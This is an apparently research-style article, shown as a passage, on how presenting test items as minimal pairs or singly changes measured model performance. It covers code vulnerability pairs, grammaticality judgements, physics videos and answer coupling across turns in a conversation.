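The difference between the two functions is a better cue than their lengths, so models probably don't rely on length alone. In the example of the user's name, the two versions differ only in one line, which checks a length. A model that sees both can ignore the rest of the code and only has to recognise that a length check looks like a security fix. If it sees only the vulnerable version, it has to find the place where a necessary check is missing, among all the places where a function might reasonably do without one.

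Showing both versions together also makes some pairs answerable that aren't answerable separately. Ding and colleagues note that a single function often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is safe. The code that calls our example function may already have rejected long names, which would make the missing check harmless. Someone who sees only the function can't know this, but someone who sees both versions can still tell which one is repaired, and that is enough to be scored correct. The same applies to functions that Ding and colleagues found were wrongly labelled vulnerable. A model that correctly calls such a function safe fails the pair in a separate test, but in a joint test it can be marked correct for identifying which version came first.

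The low scores on the separate test are therefore partly due to missing information, and Cichoń and Dmitruk note that they had no human results on these pairs to show how much. But the joint test avoids this problem by changing the task. It resembles reviewing a proposed fix, where a developer sees the code before and after, and a developer has no repaired version to compare when looking for unknown flaws.

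### Order and wording

The order of the two functions also matters. If it is fixed, position bias would produce either correct pairs or reversed ones, depending on which position the model prefers. Randomizing the order would make position bias produce about as many correct pairs as reversed ones.

GPT-3.5 reversed nearly four pairs for every one it got right, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed more than three. Guessing can't produce such lopsided results, and neither can position bias if the order was random. Two explanations fit the scores. The order may have been fixed, or mostly the same, and these models preferred the wrong position. Or they may have noticed a real difference between the functions and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, for instance by finding the version with more code more suspicious. The high scores are also in doubt, because a model that preferred the right position could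 score well without recognizing the vulnerable code.

The results give further evidence about the prompt's wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B cleared both in 81.3%. A prompt stating that exactly one function was vulnerable would have ruled out both answers, so either the prompt left all four outcomes open or these models ignored part of it. Gao and colleagues took their prompts from Ding and colleagues, whose templates have room for only one function, so they must have adapted them for the pairs. Even small changes in wording could affect how readily a model assumes that the labels must differ.

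The TREAT project has published the PrimeVul test data as Code-TREAT's *PrimeVul_original*, so other researchers can test these possibilities directly. Running the same model on the same pairs in both orders would measure the effect of position. To measure the effect of joint presentation, they could also give that model each function in a fresh context, which would avoid the differences in models and samples that complicate the comparison here.

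### Information that the verdicts don't use

Cichoń and Dmitruk also looked for signs that models pick up the difference between the versions even when they see them separately. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads. They trained it on correctly labeled functions and used it to score functions from other software projects. The model read each function separately. They then compared the two scores in each pair and counted the pair as correct if the vulnerable version scored higher than the repaired one.

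Differences in length could also help the probe, so Cichoń and Dmitruk looked separately at 564 pairs in which the two versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the probe ranked a median of 78% of these pairs correctly. A classifier that used only the words and symbols in the code, without any language model, ranked 64% correctly.

The models' written verdicts were much worse. For the six models that Cichoń and Dmitruk examined most closely, the verdicts ranked between 50% and 57% of the full 1,000 pairs correctly, counting equal verdicts as half right. The researchers also asked these models a direct question about each function and compared the probability of "yes" for the two versions. This comparison needs no threshold, but it ranked only 45% to 55% of pairs correctly. By contrast, comparing probabilities for the shopping records in the first section revealed a good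 deal of ability that the yes-or-no answers had hidden. A badly placed threshold alone therefore does not explain the poor results of these six small models.

Cichoń and Dmitruk infer that missing information doesn't explain the low scores, because the activations contain a signal that distinguishes the versions. But that signal may have little to do with recognising vulnerabilities. The probe did almost equally well on every model. Its accuracy on all pairs was 81% for Qwen3-1.7B and 82% for Qwen3-14B, which has about eight times as many parameters. If the probe were drawing on knowledge of security, its accuracy should have been noticeably higher on the larger model. The probe more likely learned patterns common in security fixes, such as an extra check followed by an early exit.

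The 125 pairs in which the vulnerable version was longer support this reading. Developers had fixed the flaws in these pairs by removing code, and the probe's median accuracy fell to 55%. Its high score on pairs of similar length therefore doesn't show that it can recognise flaws in general. The probe's ranking also doesn't show that a model could give correct verdicts on single functions, since Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't report how well the probe does with a fixed threshold.

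The same 125 pairs would make a useful joint test. A model that understands the flaw should label both functions correctly, but one that assumes the shorter function is vulnerable, or that the version with an extra check is the repaired one, will tend to swap the labels.

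## Sentence acceptability: judging one sentence or choosing between two

Linguists use minimal pairs much like the code pairs in PrimeVul, except that the flaw is a grammatical error. One such pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and the ungrammatical "The cats annoys Tim." *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs generated from templates, 1,000 for each of 67 contrasts in English grammar. Some contrasts are subtler than verb agreement. For example, "The truck has clearly tipped over" is fine, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not.

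A tester can use a pair like this in three ways:

- Show the model one sentence and ask whether it is grammatically correct.
- Show it both sentences and ask which is better.
- Calculate how probable the model considers each sentence, then compare the two probabilities.

The last method works because a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the sentence's probability. Suppose a model gives "annoy" a probability of 1 in 500 after "The cats", and "annoys" 1 in 50,000. "The cats" contributes the same factor to both sentences. If "Tim" is equally likely after either verb, the correct sentence is 100 times as probable as the other, and the tester counts the pair as correct.

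The sentences are presented independently, because the model processes each one in a fresh context. But the result is still a relative judgement, as with the shopping records in the first section, because it shows which sentence has the higher probability, not whether either is acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues chose this method partly because there was no generally accepted way to decide from a sentence's probability whether it is acceptable. Probability also depends on a sentence's length and how common its words are, so they kept these as similar as possible within each pair. GPT-2, the best model they tested, gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 81.5% of pairs.

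### How people judge one sentence or two

Experiments on people also detect more differences when participants see both sentences. In 2013, Sprouse and colleagues tested judgements that linguists had published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Haeussler and Juzek report that the team drew a random sample of 150 sentences marked as bad or doubtful, and found or wrote a good counterpart for each. The team then checked whether ordinary speakers also thought the marked sentence was worse. Of 148 contrasts, 95% were significant in the expected direction when people chose between the two sentences, compared with 88% when they rated each sentence on a seven-point scale.

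People choosing between two sentences see both and give a simpler kind of answer than people rating one. Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020), in *The effect of three basic task features*, separated these two differences using ten experiments that varied whether people saw related sentences singly or together, how many response options they had, and whether the options had labels. Showing the sentences together made the experiments clearly more sensitive to differences in acceptability, whatever the response scale. Elimination probably can't explain this, because people who rate two sentences on a scale can give both the same rating.

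This sensitivity is useful to a linguist who wants to know whether a rule makes any difference to speakers, but a difference doesn't show that the worse sentence is unacceptable. Haeussler and Juzek point out that the main test in the 2013 study considered only the direction of the difference, so a pair could pass even if people thought both sentences were fine.

### The dispute over the "yes" bias

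In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models whether single sentences were grammatical. They tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each sentence ten times. The models' answers were right only 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of all answers were "yes". People did much better on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models weren't sensitive to the errors.

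Their figures suggest that the models had a little sensitivity. Half the sentences were grammatical, so each model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers determine how often it accepted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The last column gives d′, the measure of sensitivity used in the tests on people.

| Model | Answers right | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted | d′ |
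|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% | 0.47 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% | 0.45 |

Davinci3 had the lowest accuracy but the highest d′, because its default "yes" hid more of what it could distinguish. Even so, a neutral threshold would have raised its accuracy only to about 63%. The bias therefore accounts for only part of the poor results. (These values are rough, since they pool different kinds of error.)

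Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing probabilities. They wrote a matching counterpart for each of Dentella and colleagues' sentences and checked whether the models gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every kind of sentence except those with clauses nested inside one another, where people's accuracy was 47.1%. People also accepted sentences more often when the models gave them a higher probability relative to their counterparts, with a correlation of about 0.7 for both versions of GPT-3.

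Hu and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means, so a model can fail it despite having learned the grammatical rule. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella object that comparing two sentences replaces an absolute judgement with a relative one. People can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected copy, and the human answers used to evaluate the models were judgements of single sentences. Leivada and colleagues also tried to separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones with a probability threshold. The best threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

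Leivada and colleagues stress how close these figures are to the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no answers. The match is probably a coincidence, because a model's "yes" depends on how it interprets the question, while the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and topic.

The bias may have come more from the prompt than from showing one sentence at a time. Dentella and colleagues had told people to press one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", but had given the models an open question. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same two options, the "yes" bias disappeared for every model except davinci2. Both versions of GPT-3 still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. The test still used single sentences, so the newer models could apparently make absolute judgements once the answer options were clear.

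Leivada and colleagues dispute how Hu and colleagues coded the answers. One model responded with a sentence ending in a stray "C", the letter for "correct", and Hu and colleagues counted that as a correct answer. Leivada and colleagues give only this example, so it's unclear how much such answers affected the scores.

The people in the original study didn't judge the sentences in complete isolation either. Each person saw ten sentences of one grammatical type, ten times each and in random order, whereas the models received all eight types mixed together. People could therefore compare a new sentence with similar ones they remembered. Their accuracy improved over the repetitions, which could be due to such comparisons or to practice.

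Their answers also show disagreements that a forced choice would hide. Hu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as wrong. If those participants had to choose between this sentence and "Gary perhaps still drives to work", they might all choose the second, and the researcher wouldn't learn that many of them accept both.

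*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the debate, says that the probability results strongly qualify the negative ones. That is reasonable as a claim about whether the models had learned the grammatical contrasts. But checking essays with a model requires a correct verdict on each sentence, so the yes-or-no results for davinci2 and davinci3 are the relevant ones for that use.

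### Why one threshold fails

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model can rank nearly every pair correctly even when no single probability threshold separates acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. In this account, a sentence's probability depends on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it without an error.

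Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small probability of making an error, and K the number of different errors someone could make. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probabilities are approximately:

- Correct sentence: P(m)
- Sentence with one particular error: P(m) × ε/K

Dividing one probability by the other cancels P(m), so the correct sentence in a pair is K/ε times as probable as the incorrect one, however common the message is. With an error rate (ε) of 1 in 100 and ten possible errors (K), it is 1,000 times as probable. The table applies this ratio to a common message and a rare one.

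| | Correct sentence | Sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

Comparing the two sentences in each row gives the right answer both times. But no probability threshold can classify all four sentences correctly, because any threshold that rejects the common message with an error also rejects the rare message without one, which is one-hundredth as probable.

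In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. People seldom write about more than one moon, and the rarity of "moons" outweighs the error in the verb.

The researchers tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B ranked about 80% of the English pairs correctly. When the researchers pooled the English sentences and ignored the pairs, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with the best methods of adjusting for length and word frequency.

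The same effect makes similar items easier to compare in tests on people. If grammatical sentences outscored ungrammatical ones 60% of the time in random pairs, a correlation of 0.9 between the scores of the two sentences in a minimal pair would raise this to about 79%, under the formula given there. The higher score doesn't require any more grammatical knowledge.

The account answers one of Leivada and colleagues' arguments by showing that a model can learn a grammatical rule even if no fixed probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It doesn't show that the model can recognise an error in a single sentence. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit what it is testing, and that language models learn to predict text rather than to give verdicts on it. This is a good reason to use probabilities to study what a model has learned, but a tester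 who needs to know whether the model's verdicts are reliable still has to ask for them.

The explanation also depends on the two sentences expressing nearly the same message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" isn't, but "He" is a much more common way to start a sentence than "Cordelia". A model could assign the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability for that reason alone. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which applies the approach outside grammar, warns that a simple comparison can also be misleading because different wordings compete for probability.

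### The same pairs tested in several ways

Results from different studies also differ because the studies use different sentences and models. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, avoided this problem by using the same 735 pairs for all three methods. They tested six models, three of them versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, with three wordings of each question. In one experiment, they asked whether a single sentence was good English, and counted the answer as "yes" if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". In another, they showed both sentences and asked which was better, averaging over the two orders.

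Every model that performed above chance did better when given both sentences. Comparing the sentences' probabilities directly usually worked at least as well as asking either kind of question. Hu and Levy conclude that minimal pairs help reveal what models have learned.

But their experiment changed two things at once. Showing both sentences let the model compare them and also removed the threshold between "yes" and "no". Signal detection theory predicts higher accuracy without a threshold even if the model gains no new evidence from seeing the sentences together.

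Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, removed the threshold from the single-sentence test as well. They asked about each sentence separately, recorded the probability of "yes", and chose the sentence with the higher probability. They also put both sentences in one prompt and had the models choose between A and B. The table gives the percentage of BLiMP pairs each model got right. Chance is 50% in every column.

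| Model | Separate, sentence probabilities compared | Separate, probabilities of "yes" compared | Together, choice of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 79.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 77.1% | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| Mixtral | 82.5% | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 82.3% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2 | 80.4% | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 79.7% | 86.8% | 82.5% |

Five of the six models did better when they were given the sentences separately and a script compared the probabilities of "yes" than when they chose A or B. On a similar Chinese test, all six did. Across both tests, the average advantage was about 5.5 percentage points.

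This suggests that much of the improvement in Hu and Levy's experiment came from removing the threshold. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But Ide and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that showing a model both sentences generally helps it judge grammar.

Position bias explains part of the disadvantage. Mixtral chose A in 70.1% of the BLiMP pairs, although the correct sentence was equally likely to be A or B. Given its overall accuracy, it must have been right about 97% of the time when the answer was A and 56% when it was B. Removing this preference would raise its score to about 84% in the forced-choice model, which matches its score from separate questions. For the other five models, the same correction adds less than one point. (It may miss some of the bias, since the figures are averages over five prompts, and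 opposite preferences would cancel out.)

Ide and colleagues suggest that the models also had trouble using the labels A and B. In another method, they wrote a text saying that sentence A was acceptable and sentence B was not, followed by the two sentences. They compared the probability of the whole text with that of a version in which the two sentences were swapped. The model didn't have to choose a letter, but it still had to connect the labels to the sentences. Accuracy on BLiMP fell to between 58.5% and 72.1%.

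None of these scores shows how often the models would have judged single sentences correctly. In the middle column, a model that accepted both sentences could still get the pair right. Ide and colleagues could have counted such cases from the same probabilities, but they report only the comparison.

The ranking of the methods also varies with the language. On BLiMP, which is in English, comparing "yes" probabilities worked best for five of the six models. On the Chinese test, the best method for every model was to put each sentence after a statement that it was acceptable and compare the probabilities of the resulting texts. This method still favours shorter sentences, whereas sentence length had little effect on the "yes" comparison.

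Ide and colleagues combined several methods to get 90.2% of BLiMP pairs right with Qwen2, and they describe this as 1.6 points above human performance. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the human figure of 88.6% is how often individual people agreed with the expected answer, though Ide and colleagues took it to be the majority vote of 20 people. The majority vote agreed 96.4% of the time, so Qwen2 did slightly better than a typical individual but worse than the group. The people also saw both sentences together, while Qwen2 saw them separately.

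All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. The studies are still useful for comparing the methods, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for such comparisons. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to them for one version of GPT-3.5 in 2023. If a model returns only text, a tester has to ask it to judge one sentence or choose between two.

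### What elimination adds

A model asked which of two sentences is better gives only one answer, so it can't infer a second answer from the first. It can choose A because it found an error in B, without examining A closely. This is legitimate because the task is only to rank the sentences, and one clear error is enough to do that.

Elimination becomes a problem if the tester turns the choice into two verdicts. Qwen2 chose the better sentence in 80.8% of pairs. Marking the chosen sentence "correct" and the other "incorrect" would give it a pair score of 80.8%, even though it never gave a verdict on either sentence. This would also raise the score for random guessing from 25% to 50%. The tester can inflate scores in the same way by showing both sentences, saying that exactly one is correct, and asking the model to label each.

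Seeing both sentences can also make an error easier to find, as with the missing length check in the code example. One of Dentella and colleagues' ungrammatical sentences, about an athlete's trophy, ends "hired as a spokesman was stolen later", with no "won" before "was". The missing verb is easy to overlook among the nested clauses, but it stands out beside the complete sentence.

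## Physics videos: which of two is impossible, or is this one impossible?

Researchers test models' grasp of physics by checking whether an impossible event is harder for a model to predict than a possible one. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, liken this to the way linguists compare sentence probabilities. They adapted the idea from experiments on infants, where psychologists use looking time to detect surprise at events that break the laws of physics.

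Their computer-generated videos come in sets of four. In one set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos and changes in the two impossible ones. The four videos combine two beginnings with two endings, so the possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same images. Other sets test whether objects keep their shape and move along continuous paths.

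### Relative and absolute error

The system under test gives each video a plausibility score, and Riochet and colleagues calculate two error rates from these scores:

- The relative error is the share of sets in which the two possible videos have a lower total score than the two impossible ones.
- The absolute error is one minus the area under the ROC curve for all the videos. It is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible video scores higher than a randomly chosen possible one.

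Both errors are 50% for random scores. The relative error uses the same rule as Winoground's matching score, with beginnings and endings in place of images and captions, so the relative error isn't affected if a model finds scenes with two objects harder to predict.

The absolute error has no such protection. Suppose a model gives the following surprise scores, where a higher score means a less plausible video. (For simplicity, each scene has two videos instead of four.)

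| Scene | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Three balls | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Three balls, moving camera | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The impossible video is more surprising than the possible one in every scene, so the relative error is zero. But the possible video with the moving camera is more surprising than the impossible videos in the other two scenes. Of the nine ways to pair an impossible video with a possible one, three are in the wrong order, so the absolute error is 33%. No single threshold classifies more than four of the six videos correctly, or both videos in more than one scene.

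Riochet and colleagues reported both errors for networks that they had trained on possible videos to predict where objects would be in later frames. These are the results for one type of network when the impossible event happened in plain view:

| Concept | Frames predicted ahead | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 5 | 9% | 33% |
| Object permanence | 35 | 7% | 37% |
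| Shape constancy | 5 | 16% | 40% |
| Shape constancy | 35 | 11% | 43% |
| Continuity | 5 | 28% | 40% |
| Continuity | 35 | 32% | 46% |

When a screen hid the event, both errors were close to 50%. These networks are now only of historical interest, but they show that the two measures can rank systems differently. Predicting further ahead reduced the relative error for permanence and shape but increased the absolute error, although the differences are small.

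### V-JEPA: almost perfect on pairs

The gap is much larger for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos by predicting an internal representation of missing parts instead of their pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured its surprise as the difference between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from the actual frames, then took either the average or the maximum over each video. The table gives error rates on the IntPhys test set for the largest version of the model.

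| Measure | Object permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, pairs, average surprise | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| V-JEPA, pairs, maximum surprise | 4.4% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| V-JEPA, single videos, average surprise | 38.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| V-JEPA, single videos, maximum surprise | 19.2% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| People, pairs | 12.5% | 14.5% | 30.0% |
| People, single videos | 24.0% | 26.0% | 38.0% |

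When scored by average surprise, V-JEPA made almost no errors on pairs but had an error rate of nearly 40% on single videos. The model processed each video separately in both cases, and a script compared the results.

Differences between scenes explain most of this. On a smaller development set, violating object permanence raised average surprise by about 0.008, but among the possible videos alone, surprise had a standard deviation of 0.016. If surprise follows a normal distribution, these figures predict a single-video error of about 35%, close to the 38.3% measured on the test set.

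The continuity results contain another sign of the same problem. With average surprise, the single-video error was 28.4% for events in plain view and 31.3% for hidden events, but 37.1% for all the videos together. If each figure pools all the videos of its type, comparisons between a visible event and a hidden one must have been wrong about 44% of the time. The absolute error therefore depends on how varied the test scenes are, as well as on the model.

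Maximum surprise works better for single videos because it uses only the most surprising moment, so the general difficulty of the scene affects it less. For pairs, the effect of difficulty cancels out, and averaging surprise over the whole video gives a more reliable comparison.

V-JEPA's advantage over people on pairs is less impressive than it looks. Riochet and colleagues showed each participant 40 randomly chosen videos, one at a time, and asked for ratings from 1 to 6. The human figures for pairs presumably come from comparing these ratings, which were usually from different people. Someone who watched two matching videos side by side would probably do better. The comparison on single videos is fairer. V-JEPA's error on these, using maximum surprise, was four to eight percentage points lower than people's. However, the participants were online workers who took about seven minutes for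 all 40 videos, so their performance is a modest standard.

### Language models: two videos or one

Garrido and colleagues tested multimodal language models, which accept video and answer in text. They put both videos in one prompt, told the model that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which one. They shuffled the order of the videos to guard against position bias. Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly better than untrained networks.

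These scores and V-JEPA's pair scores both measure relative judgement and have a chance level of 50%. However, the language models had to compare two videos in one context, whereas a script did the comparing for V-JEPA. Gemini also declined to choose in about 10–15% of cases, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted this as an error. Scoring those answers as random guesses would add five to eight percentage points to its score.

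*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) instead showed language models one video at a time and asked whether the objects behaved plausibly. Its scenes are more realistic, often with a moving camera, and hide the important event from view. Bordes and colleagues say they showed the videos singly because current models can't process several in one context, which is surprising because Garrido and colleagues had already given such models two.

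Bordes and colleagues tested models that predict video both by comparing surprise within pairs and by classifying single videos. Their main table lists prediction models and language models together under "accuracy", without specifying the measure. It appears to mix the two measures. V-JEPA 2's score of 57.51% on the main set matches 291 of 506 pairs, and the other prediction models' scores also match whole numbers of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.63% matches 563 of 1,012 videos, but no whole number of pairs.

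| Model | Probable measure | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Pairs ordered correctly | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single videos judged correctly | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | Single videos judged correctly | 96.4% | 92.4% |

If so, V-JEPA 2's small lead over Gemini doesn't mean it is the better model. By the formula for forced choice, a model that judges 56.1% of single videos correctly with a neutral threshold would order about 59% of unrelated pairs correctly, and probably more of the matched ones. That would place Gemini slightly ahead, although the held-out set's 172 pairs are too few to establish such a small difference. Bordes and colleagues found that the prediction models scored slightly above chance on pairs and closer to chance on single videos.

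The people in this test had an advantage that the language models lacked. Each person judged up to 96 videos in random order, including all four versions of every scene they were given, so they could remember one version when they saw another and notice what had changed. They didn't know how many videos were impossible, which makes elimination unlikely. The reported human score is also a majority vote of three people. These conditions probably explain only a small part of the 40-point gap.

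Neither study showed the same language model the same videos both together and separately. *MVPBench* (2026), a test of how well models compare videos, made this comparison, but not for physics. Across five tasks, three models on average agreed with human judgements 10 to 27 percentage points more often when they saw the videos together than when they scored each one separately and a script compared the scores. Ide and colleagues found the opposite for sentences, where separate questions usually worked better, so it is still unclear how showing physics videos together affects results.

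### Minimal Video Pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 55,000 multiple-choice questions about videos from nine sources, including robot recordings and earlier physics tests. Each video is paired with a similar-looking one that has the same question but the opposite answer. The model answers the question for each video separately and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

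People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at publication in June 2025 scored 40.2%. That model could have answered up to 70% of the individual questions correctly.

More recent scores are higher, but for a different task. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, turned some of the questions into a choice between "plausible" and "implausible" and trained probes to classify videos from the internal representations of video models. Their best probe on V-JEPA got both videos right in 95.0% of pairs. This is a strong result for absolute judgement, because the probe classified each video separately. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, and a simpler one on the same model scored only 47.5%. The result shows that V-JEPA's representations contain useful information, but it doesn't show that V-JEPA could answer the original questions.

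The same researchers also trained probes on IntPhys 2. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. This is the strict group rule from Winoground, and chance is one in six. The best result, 73.9%, came from VideoMAE. That is far above chance, but the test appears to have had only about 51 scenes, judging by the published averages. Bordes and colleagues had also intended the labels for analysing errors, not for training.

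The most recent comparable evidence for language models comes from *TimeBlind* (2026), which uses pairs of videos that look alike but differ in the timing of events. The best of more than 20 models got both videos right in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Meta's *Leaderboard* accepts scores for newer models on a selection of about 5,000 Minimal Video Pairs items and on the held-out part of IntPhys 2.

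### Which measure supports a claim of understanding?

The case for comparing matched videos is that it isolates the physical violation. A model may find a scene hard to predict because the camera moves or leaves blow across the view, which has nothing to do with knowing that objects don't vanish. A model can therefore be sensitive to physics and still have a high absolute error. Riochet and colleagues describe their test as a diagnostic tool, and the relative error suits that purpose.

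Whatever the two videos share cancels out, but any other difference between them can decide the result, so they need to be closely matched. On GRASP, another set of physics videos, Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks, which can't have learned any physics, got 58% of pairs right when the test was whether unsupported objects fall. V-JEPA clearly did much better on the same pairs, at 98%, but its score should be compared with 58% rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

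A system in use also has no matching video to compare with, so a warehouse robot that sees a box disappear has to recognise the problem from that scene alone. V-JEPA's average surprise would be a poor alarm, despite its nearly perfect pair scores, because many ordinary scenes would produce more surprise than a simple scene with a vanishing box.

Garrido and colleagues' pair results support the claim that V-JEPA's predictions are sensitive to object permanence, shape and continuity. To claim that it can recognise an impossible event, they need the single-video results, which are much weaker even with maximum surprise and don't include a threshold. People in both IntPhys tests first watched eight or ten possible videos, which gave them some idea of what was normal. Researchers could use a model's surprise at similar videos to set a threshold, then count how many new videos it classifies correctly.

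## Two questions in one conversation: how the first answer shifts the second

Asking the two variants in separate messages of the same conversation still presents them jointly, because the first variant and the model's answer to it are in the context when the model answers the second.

The model answers the first variant before it sees the second. Its first answer is therefore the same as in a separate test, unless the instructions mention pairs, and it can't choose to start with the easier variant. At best, it gets the second variant right whenever it got the first one right, so the pair score can't exceed its accuracy on first variants. The test-taker in the first section, at k = 0.5, could reach a pair score of 75% this way, compared with 88% if both variants are visible from the start and 56% if they are separate.

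### How far one answer moves the next

The first answer can affect the second even if nothing suggests to the model that the two should differ. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this effect in 22 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. It used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 entities, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. The questions about chess included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess dangerous?". Asking each pair of questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

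Each conversation began with a system prompt (the standing instructions before the first message) that told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. The first question followed, then an answer that Armstrong inserted as the model's own, then the second question. Armstrong ran every conversation once with "Yes" as the inserted answer and once with "No". Nothing else differed, so any change in the second answer must come from that word.

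Armstrong calls the change the "coupling" and measures it in log-odds. The log-odds of "yes" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They are 0 when "yes" has a probability of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%.

Coupling = (log-odds of a second "yes" after a first "yes") − (log-odds of a second "yes" after a first "no")

If a model answers "yes" to the second question with a probability of 73% after a first answer of "yes" and 50% after a first answer of "no", the coupling is +1. A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same answer to the second question more likely, and a negative coupling means that it makes the same answer less likely.

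In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, the change was 71 points and always towards the same answer. The averages are low partly because the models were already sure of many answers. When asked the second question alone, the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) gave their answer a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of the test pairs. Lowering the log-odds by 2 would reduce a probability of 99% only to 93%.

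The sign of the coupling varied more than its size. The share of question pairs with a positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100%. It was above half in all three base models but below half in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, where a "yes" to the first question made a "yes" to the second less likely more often than not. Some of this negative coupling is sensible, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has less reason to call it a vegetable.

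The mechanism is general, though. Armstrong compared each model's activations after an inserted "yes" with those after an inserted "no" and found a direction (a consistent pattern of difference) that was much the same for every topic. Removing that direction across a range of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%. Most of the effect thus depends on a general trace of having said "yes" or "no", although the second question largely determines which way that trace shifts the second answer.

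The same direction seems to carry part of a model's default answer. In two Qwen3 models, removing it reversed at least a third of the answers to questions asked alone, even when Armstrong used a gentler version that left the first word of the context untouched.

Changing the system prompt can reverse the effect. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a positive coupling in 12% of pairs with the survey prompt and in 81% with a prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant. In the five other models that Armstrong tested with both prompts, the share changed by at most about 17 percentage points.

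Armstrong describes this as a reversal of the circuit that reads the earlier answer. Under the survey prompt, ten attention heads, components that pass information from earlier words to later ones, carried all of the coupling. Under the assistant prompt, they contributed −70% of it. But the coupling had also changed sign, so these heads may have kept pushing towards the opposite answer while other heads outweighed them. The second answers changed in the same way under either explanation.

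### What the shift does to a pair score

Armstrong's questions were related, but they weren't minimal pairs. Many had no agreed answer, and nothing required the two answers to differ. Armstrong also inserted the first answers into the conversation, and a model may be affected differently by an answer it gave itself. Any conclusion about minimal pairs is therefore an inference.

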